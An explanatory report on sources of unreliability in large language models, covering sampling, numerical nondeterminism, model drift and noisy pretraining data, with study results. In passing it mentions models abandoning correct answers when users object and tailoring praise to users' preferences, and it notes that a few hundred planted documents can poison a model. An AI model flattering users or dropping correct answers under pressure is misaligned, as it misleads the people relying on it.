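# Why large language models behave unreliably: training noise, miscalibrated confidence, missing feedback and sensitivity to wording

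## What is unstable behaviour in a language model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. These models fail in ways that ordinary software mostly does not. They can give different answers to the same question, state something false in the same assured tone as something true, and switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a small change of wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI.

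### From training text to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" 85%, "Sydney" 10% and everything else the remaining 5%. The software running the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "Canberra". Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in ten continues with "Sydney". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

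The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which they use a verifier (a program, an answer key or another model) to determine which of the model's outputs earn a reward. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and users interact with the model through prompts.

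Researchers have proposed four causes of unreliable behaviour, which act at different points along this path:

- Training noise acts in both training stages: wrong, contradictory or mislabelled material in the text, the labels or the rewards teaches the model errors and conflicting habits.
- Miscalibrated confidence, a mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right, takes shape during training and does its damage in use, when a guess looks just like knowledge.
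- Missing feedback acts mostly in use, where the model builds on its own earlier tokens and the consequences of a wrong answer do not return to correct it.
- Sensitivity to wording acts when the prompt arrives: typos, tone, layout or rephrasing shift the probabilities although the task has stayed the same.

Popular accounts give similar explanations. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026), written for students, lists benchmarks that reward guessing, training data full of half-truths, and models that have learned from human feedback to please. Random variation is separate from the four causes in this report's title. Sampling can change an answer even when nothing is wrong with the training data or the prompt, and tiny differences in computer arithmetic can do so even under greedy decoding.

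### Being wrong and being inconsistent

Instability here means unwanted variation in a model's answers, either across repeated runs or across inputs that mean the same thing. Some variation is wanted, since someone who asks for a poem ten times probably hopes for ten different poems. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. It is robust if it performs as well when the input or the conditions change in ways that should not matter.

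Both properties are distinct from accuracy, and an average score cannot tell them apart. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A always answers the same 80 questions correctly and fails the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Both average 80%, but if the test is repeated ten times, Model A gets the same questions right in every run, while the questions Model B gets right change from run to run.

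| Measure over ten runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right in all ten runs | 80% | 11% |
| Questions right in at least one run | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Chance that two runs agree on being right or wrong | 100% | 68% |
| Questions right in six or more runs | 80% | 97% |

The 11% is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times. The bottom row matters in practice because a user who asks model B each question ten times and takes the majority answer will be right on nearly every question, while repetition doesn't help with model A. However, a user can learn which questions model A gets wrong and avoid them, which isn't possible with model B.

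Research on the four causes uses three kinds of measure. Agreement across runs is the share of repeated runs, or pairs of runs, that give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Success in all of *k* runs, often written pass^k, is the share of tasks that a model gets right every time in *k* attempts. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if any one of the *k* attempts succeeds, so it tends to overstate the reliability of an erratic model. A pass^k score means little unless *k* is also given. Model B, for example, scores 80% at one run, 33% at five and 11% at ten. The spread between best and worst prompt measures sensitivity to wording. A researcher gives the model the same tasks in several phrasings, scores each phrasing separately, and subtracts the lowest score from the highest.

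Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), who approach the subject from industrial engineering, argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* for all-of-*k* reporting, because they hold that average accuracy measures only capability. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence from those conditions. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person, though a plain accuracy score would usually mark that as a failure.

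### One question, ten times

*Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a consistency test by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in nine marketing and management journals, and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research had supported each one. The free version in mid-2024, GPT-3.5, was right 76.5% of the time, and GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in mid-2025. The team's measure of consistency across the ten runs rose from 80.2% to 86.8%, and the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly in all ten runs rose from 66.3% to 72.9%.

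Models A and B have the same accuracy as ChatGPT had in 2025, so the three can be compared directly. Model A would have got 80% of the hypotheses right in all ten runs, and model B 11%. ChatGPT got 72.9% right in all ten, which is close to model A, so most of what it got right, it got right every time. The other 27.1% includes any hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong in all ten runs, so the share on which its answer changed may be smaller. Its accuracy within that group works out at about one run in four, which fits a mixture of consistent errors and changing answers. Cicek did see cases that split five to five.

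ChatGPT did much worse on hypotheses that the research had not supported, correctly identifying only 13.6% of them in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. Because overall accuracy still reached 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much. The researchers corrected for guessing against a baseline of 50%, which looks too generous to the model here. A strong bias towards answering "true" also raises consistency, so some of the 86.8% consistency may reflect that bias rather than an understanding of the material.

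The study has other limits. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in mid-2024, GPT-5 mini was a small one, and two models a year apart are too few to establish a trend. The team tested only ChatGPT, although Cicek has obtained similar data from other tools, according to Rambler's *Эксперимент показал, что по-настоящему думать ИИ научится очень нескоро*. Chat products also ordinarily sample their tokens, so repeating a question cannot alone show whether the answer changed because of random sampling or one of the four proposed causes. The study does establish that in 2025 a widely available model could still answer both yes and no to an identically worded question.

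### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University released a much broader set of measurements in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine-learning conference. The revision corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so figures that circulated before it may no longer hold. The measurements cover agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a database, and so take actions as well as give answers. The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and divided them into twelve metrics.

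| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same behaviour under identical conditions | Five runs of each task, with a comparison of outcomes, actions and costs | Low agreement in outcomes for all models |
| Robustness | Steady performance when conditions change | Five paraphrases of each task, random tool failures, changes of data format | Near the ceiling for failures and formats; wide differences between models for paraphrases |
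| Predictability | Confidence that tells successes from failures | The agent's own confidence rating after each task, set against the result | Better match with accuracy in recent models; mixed results in telling good runs from bad |
| Safety | Limited harm when something goes wrong | Another language model's judgement of rule violations and their severity | Clearly fewer violations in recent models |

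They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Tool failures occurred with a probability of 0.2, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

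The researchers calculated an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still score well. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The researchers concluded from these results that gains in capability do not automatically bring reliability.

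Some of the evidence for that claim depends on the formula used to score consistency. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task over the repeated runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a series of models improves on a hard task from 20% to 50% to 80%, their consistency goes from 0.36 to 0 and back to 0.36. A model that has just begun to solve a task will therefore look less consistent than a weaker model that never solves it. The researchers suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways of reaching a solution. That may be right, but the formula alone could produce some of the same pattern.

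The same formula sets a minimum consistency score, which rises as accuracy approaches 100%. At 80% average accuracy, the score can range from 0.36 (model B) to 1 (model A), though with only five runs, chance would push model B's measured score up to about 0.49. At 95% accuracy the score cannot fall below 0.81, and at 99% it cannot fall below 0.96. Enough capability on a given set of tasks therefore forces consistency on those tasks. This lends some weight to an objection discussed in the paper, that sufficient capability makes reliability a redundant idea. The objection is not decisive, because people keep giving agents harder work, where accuracy drops back into the range in which a model can be steady or erratic.

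The group set the temperature to zero so that sampling would not add variation between runs. Users cannot set a temperature for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so these ran on their providers' default settings. Many of the newer models may therefore have had sampling noise that the older ones did not, which could hide part of a real improvement. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable, though their reliability rose by less than their accuracy.

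The prompt measure can also miss instability. It divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and caps the result at 1. Suppose an agent scores 80% on the original wording and 70%, 76%, 78%, 80% and 86% on five paraphrases. The paraphrases average 78%, so the ratio is 0.975, which looks stable even though the best and worst wordings differ by 16 points. The ratio also doesn't change if rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct.

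The paper also lists as limits that it used only two benchmarks, with one software framework for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample, since each task counts for almost four percentage points. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved calibration markedly, because an agent that solves a task but loses the point because the answer key is wrong looks overconfident.

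On balance, greater capability does not automatically make models more reliable. Over the same two years, calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency changed little, as did the ability to tell successes from failures on GAIA. This uneven progress would be hard to explain if reliability simply followed from capability. The paper suggests that developers may have trained for the properties that improved, though this cannot be confirmed from outside the companies. The evidence does not show that capability and reliability are unrelated.

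### How long a finding stays true

Every result so far concerns particular models at a particular date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) set out to measure how quickly such results go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to effect size against model release date and compared its value on 30 September 2026 with the effect size in the original paper. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

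By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. The expired group includes several of the best-known examples of unreliability: miscounting the letters in a word, missing facts in the middle of a long document, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Invented references had also expired. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake; given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made one up. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had only weakened. The three effects that had grown stronger were models' preference for their own output when acting as judges, their tendency to match their praise to the user's known preference, and their failure to produce evenly distributed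 random numbers.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, notes that the study appeared as a web page without peer review. Widely cited findings are not a random sample, since dramatic failures attract citations and probably also repairs. The study re-used the published prompts, which does not rule out that developers fixed the famous examples more thoroughly than the underlying weakness. "Expired" describes a trend across models, and Queen and Zou point out that the effect can remain strong in some individual models. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Nature that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people now use language models, including older ones.

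These results conflict less with those of Rabanser and colleagues than they may seem to. Queen and Zou tracked the size of specific, named faults, while Rabanser and colleagues tracked variation between runs and between wordings, which can persist even as named faults disappear. The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the newest that Queen and Zou tested.

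An old demonstration of a fault is good evidence about the model tested, but applying it to current models requires a further reason, such as a repeat of the test or an argument that the cause still operates. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion holds up after the models and tools have changed. A single new release may make a ranking of models out of date, while a finding about how students trust chatbots may last for years. Publication delays add to the problem. In one of the 40 records, the newest model tested was about 287 days old, although the journal had accepted the paper only three days before publication. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

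Often nobody can repeat the original test because the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of an earlier experiment, lists ten of fifteen models measured between 30 May and 11 June 2026 as gone by 17 August.

It would also be wrong to assume that a newer model has fixed a fault found in an older one. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, discusses an experiment in which people tried to identify a relevant medical condition from a written scenario. People using GPT-4o succeeded in 42% to 54% of cases, while a control group using ordinary means such as a Google search succeeded in 55% to 67%. Reiter grants that a later model may well do better, but someone has to run the experiment before anyone can claim that it does.

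## Why can the same prompt give different answers?

A model's answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same. Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and some comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Companies also change their models and servers, and users often can't see when. Anyone measuring the effect of a typo, for example, first needs to know how much the answers vary without it. Otherwise, changes that would have happened anyway will look like effects of the typo.

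### Sampling and temperature

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature (*T*) in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier example "Canberra" had 85% and "Sydney" 10%, so "Canberra" was 8.5 times as likely at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is about 72 times as likely (8.5 squared), and at 2 it is only about three times as likely (the square root of 8.5). Many services also rule out unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, for example 95%.

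A lower temperature makes answers more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes tests of GPT-3.5 on a 100-question multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed flat between temperatures of 0 and 1, fell above 1, and approached zero near 1.6, where the text became incoherent. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro also showed little change between 0 and 1. These models are old, but there is a general reason to expect the result. A lower temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

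Temperature zero can also make a test less precise. If a model assigns an answer a 60% probability, greedy decoding gives that answer every time, so the score for the question is either 0 or 100%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee steadier answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports one measurement repeated five times on each of ten models, nine of which had no temperature control. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero, but its answers agreed across runs no more often than the other models' did, and its five results had the widest spread.

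### How greedy decoding can vary

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) involves no random choice, so identical prompts should give identical texts. In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

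The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models do an enormous number of these additions, usually in a format called BF16, which holds between two and three decimal digits. The FP32 format holds about seven.

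The order of the additions can depend on how many requests other users are sending. A server processes requests in batches to make full use of its graphics chips. When a batch is large, each of a chip's cores can work through whole sums by itself. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. Splitting a sum groups the same numbers differently, so the same question can produce slightly different probabilities on a quiet server and on a busy one.

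*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common alternative explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. He's team rejects this explanation for the computations that produce a model's answers. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time, because the software normally fixes the order of addition for a given batch size. They then wrote batch-invariant software, which adds in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in their test.

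Tiny differences in probability matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the model predicted every later token from different preceding text. The 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the texts diverged further after it.

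### How much rounding changes test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small models, two of them reasoning models. They ran each model on five benchmarks with greedy decoding, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
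|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a variation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Yet with BF16, the model wrote different texts on different set-ups for over 90% of these problems, compared with 2.2% with FP32. Most of those differences must have left the answer equally right or wrong, or cancelled out across problems. Reasoning models are more exposed to this variation because they write long texts, which have more near-ties and more room for an early change to grow.

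The team also reports that hardware affects scores averaged over repeated sampled runs, but the evidence for this is weaker. For the first model in the table, the average of 16 runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups with BF16 and 1.2 with FP32. The sampling noise that remains after averaging could account for most of both figures.

FP32 does not remove the sensitivity entirely. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most changes had no effect because rounding erased them, but a few grew as they passed through the model's layers. They also adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost exactly tied, then tried a fine grid of changes no larger than a hundred-millionth. The most likely token differed in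 about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. At higher precision, the effect still appeared, but at smaller scales.

This fits with the near-perfect FP32 results in the table. The ties were artificial, and on ordinary prompts the leading token's margin hardly changed. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains reported failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems where several models work together, but they did not test such systems.

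### What it costs to remove the variation

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of texts that differed below 3.4%. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant software took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and 42 seconds after some improvement.

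Making one user's answer reproducible can also slow down other users' requests. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Newer methods try to reduce the extra computation. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that rechecks a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, which meant 19% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B but 50% for a reasoning model. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches instead of making the software fully batch-invariant. Even batch-invariant software can give different results on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem. Commercial services currently don't guarantee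 identical outputs, according to *GYROval*.

### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so several companies may sell access to the same one. The research organisation Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that every model's score differed between providers. One of the largest differences was for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to the reading of Epoch AI's chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

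Much of that gap, which is too large for rounding to explain, comes from providers failing to deliver an answer. Some refused requests because of usage limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off early, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers after up to three retries. One provider also didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so three levels that should have differed performed the same.

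Other differences are harder to notice, such as when a provider compresses the model's weights to fewer bits (quantization) or uses different default sampling settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how to measure their combined effect. The company runs its own copy of the model as a reference, repeats each of three tests between three and ten times, and flags a provider only if its score differs from the reference by more than chance would explain.

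### Did GPT-4 get worse?

A company can also change a model without changing its name. In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The researchers compared OpenAI's March and June versions at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little sampling noise. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, at counting "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits.

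Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of capability. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The study had also marked code as a failure if the model added explanatory text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

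Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from that revised test, in which the March model got most composites right. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding because they had left out numbers with any factor below 30, whereas more than four in five of the composites in the revised study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model may have been able to identify the easy composites but guessed on the hard ones.

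The happy-number results favour the view that behaviour had changed. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average response fell from over 2,000 characters in March to ten in June. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June. Subtracting those gains leaves about 27% for March and 32% for June, so the June model was no worse without written reasoning. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Accuracy still fell for anyone whose product relied on the old behaviour, whatever the June model could have done with a different prompt.

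### Separating this variation from the four causes

Answers still vary widely between runs in some current uses. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes a test in which models judged three times whether the same simulated data supported a financial hypothesis. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 15% of the samples that contained a weak effect, below the 25% expected from coin tosses, although there were only 20 such samples. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a model used as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero.

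Variation of this size can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. Model B from the previous section, which has an 80% chance of getting any question right, will typically score within about four points of 80 on a 100-question test. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of almost six points, so a six-point drop after rewording a prompt may be due to chance. Averaging ten runs of each wording reduces that standard deviation to under two points. In Epoch AI's tests of one open model, different prompts and temperatures gave averages from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with unchanged settings varied by about as much.

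Removing the randomness altogether would make experiments repeatable and faults easier to trace. It can also help training. In a reinforcement-learning test by Thinking Machines Lab, rewards collapsed when the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Training ran smoothly when the two matched exactly, or when a statistical correction was used to account for the mismatch.

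A deterministic model can still be wrong, and it will then give the same wrong answer every time. A typo can also still change its answer, because changing the input changes the probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that enforcing determinism also hides useful variability. This argument has some merit, because disagreement between repeated samples can be a sign of low confidence. With "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, a deterministic system would write "have" every time, and a reader could not tell that "know" was almost as likely.

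## Does noisy text in pretraining make a model unreliable?

Training noise begins in pretraining, because developers collect most of the text from the public web and there is far too much of it for people to check. The harm depends less on the amount of noise than on its kind and where it appears. In the experiments below, a corpus that was one-fifth gibberish did almost no damage, while 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a specific fault.

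| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Random characters | A page that a web crawler decoded wrongly |
| False statements | An article recommending a cure that doesn't work |
| Contradictory statements | Two websites that give different opening dates for a bridge |
| Outdated statements | Medical advice that later trials reversed |
| Low-quality text | Clickbait and very short social-media posts |
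| Duplicates | One press release on 200 websites |
| Deliberate poisoning | Documents that an attacker plants to change a model's behaviour |
| Model-written text | Articles that an earlier language model generated |

### How conflicting statements divide the probabilities

Suppose a corpus contains the same sentence about a bridge 100 times, except that 70 copies say it opened in 1887 and 30 say 1889. For each token, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If the model gives 1887 a probability of *q* and 1889 the rest, and each date counts as one token, its average penalty is

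−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave 1887 a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty would be 4.6 on each of the 30 sentences with the other date. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the disagreement, without determining which date is right.

The answers a user sees depend on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1, 30% of answers give 1889, and two runs agree only 58% of the time. At 0.5, the share of 1889 falls to about 16%. Greedy decoding gives 1887 every time, which is consistent but wrong if the bridge opened in 1889. Duplicates can change the result without adding evidence. If 50 websites copy a page that says 1889, the count becomes 70 for 1887 and 80 for 1889, and the greedy answer switches to 1889.

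Real text also contains clues about its origin. If most of the 1889 sentences come from travel blogs, a model can learn to predict 1889 in text that reads like a travel blog and 1887 elsewhere. For any context *x*, meaning the text so far, the prediction with the lowest penalty is

*p*(*w* | *x*) = *λ*(*x*) · *p*<sub>noise</sub>(*w* | *x*) + (1 − *λ*(*x*)) · *p*<sub>clean</sub>(*w* | *x*),

where *w* is the next token and *λ*(*x*) is the share of noise among all the places where that context occurs. In the bridge example, *λ* is 0.3 if 1889 is the wrong date. The total share of noise in the corpus matters only through *λ*. Noise can fill a fifth of a corpus and leave *λ* at zero for every sensible prompt, or make up a millionth of it and push *λ* close to 1 for a rare one. An actual model only approximates this formula, since it has limited capacity and carries habits over from one context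 to another.

### Random characters

Gibberish comes close to the case where *λ* is zero. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), on about 8 billion tokens of web text. They mixed in random tokens at 1%, 5% or 20% of the data and trained a control model on clean text alone. On clean test text, the average penalty rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. These figures overstate the harm, because the noisy models had trained on less clean text after the same number of steps. The gap shrank when the researchers compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text.

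The paper's mathematical explanation assumes that gibberish and ordinary text never share a context. A model can then learn to predict more gibberish after gibberish without changing what it predicts after a normal sentence. The assumption is reasonable for random characters, but it fails for a false date in a well-formed sentence, so the result provides little evidence about misinformation.

The paper also warns that noise may hurt performance on later tasks, but its figures give only limited support for this. The researchers used each model's internal features to classify texts in four benchmarks. With a simple linear classifier, the control averaged 71.2%, and the three models with evenly spread noise averaged between 71.1% and 71.3%. The reported loss of about 1.5 points was for another model, whose noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That loss disappeared with a slightly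 more complex classifier. The models with evenly spread noise also predicted text from Wikipedia and arXiv slightly better than the control did.

### Junk posts from social media

Low-quality text is harder for a model to keep separate because it is ordinary language. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four post-trained models more pretraining on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and less engagement than that. The researchers then trained all the models on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

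The table shows percentage scores on two tests. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, which the models had to answer with written reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, control posts | ARC-Challenge, junk posts | RULER, control posts | RULER, junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
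| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

The damage to Llama 3 grew with the share of junk posts, though not evenly. Its ARC-Challenge score was 71.2% when a fifth of the posts were junk, 69.3% at half and 64.1% at four-fifths. The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, for which GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by the quality of their content. These low-quality posts generally did less harm than the short, popular posts that counted as junk under the first definition, and Llama 3's loss on ARC-Challenge disappeared once a fifth of the posts were good ones.

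Two further controls help separate the effect of the junk from the effect of extra pretraining. Llama 3 scored 77.2% on ARC-Challenge before the extra pretraining. The same amount of training on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, lowered this to 66.6%, and randomly chosen tweets lowered it to 66.8%. More than half of the 20-point fall with junk also occurred with clean web text. The evidence against junk is stronger on RULER, where the original model scored 93.9%, the C4 model 90.3%, the random-tweet model 76.4% and the junk model 71.0%.

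The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between the junk and control models on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. On ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, the gap barely changed (4.6 against 4.1 points), but at the lower rate the junk model was only about one point below the original. The lower rate thus prevented most of the loss, although the model also learned less from the new text.

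In most of its failures on ARC-Challenge, the junk-trained Llama 3 answered without reasoning first. Training on short posts caused some of this behavior, but training on posts that were both short and popular caused much more. Increasing instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples still left the model 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge and nine points below it on RULER.

Duplication doesn't explain the result, since the junk posts contained fewer exact duplicates than the control posts (5.1% against 14.1%). The study is good evidence that continued training on this kind of text can damage a model. It doesn't show that the same posts would damage a model when scattered through a normal pretraining corpus. It also measured accuracy, not whether answers changed between runs.

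### When bad text helps

Filtering out all unpleasant text can have drawbacks. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the data, kept the amount of clean text constant, and trained each version twice. The base models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. On one benchmark, the toxicity score was 41.4 for the model trained without 4chan text and 49.5 for the model trained with 10%.

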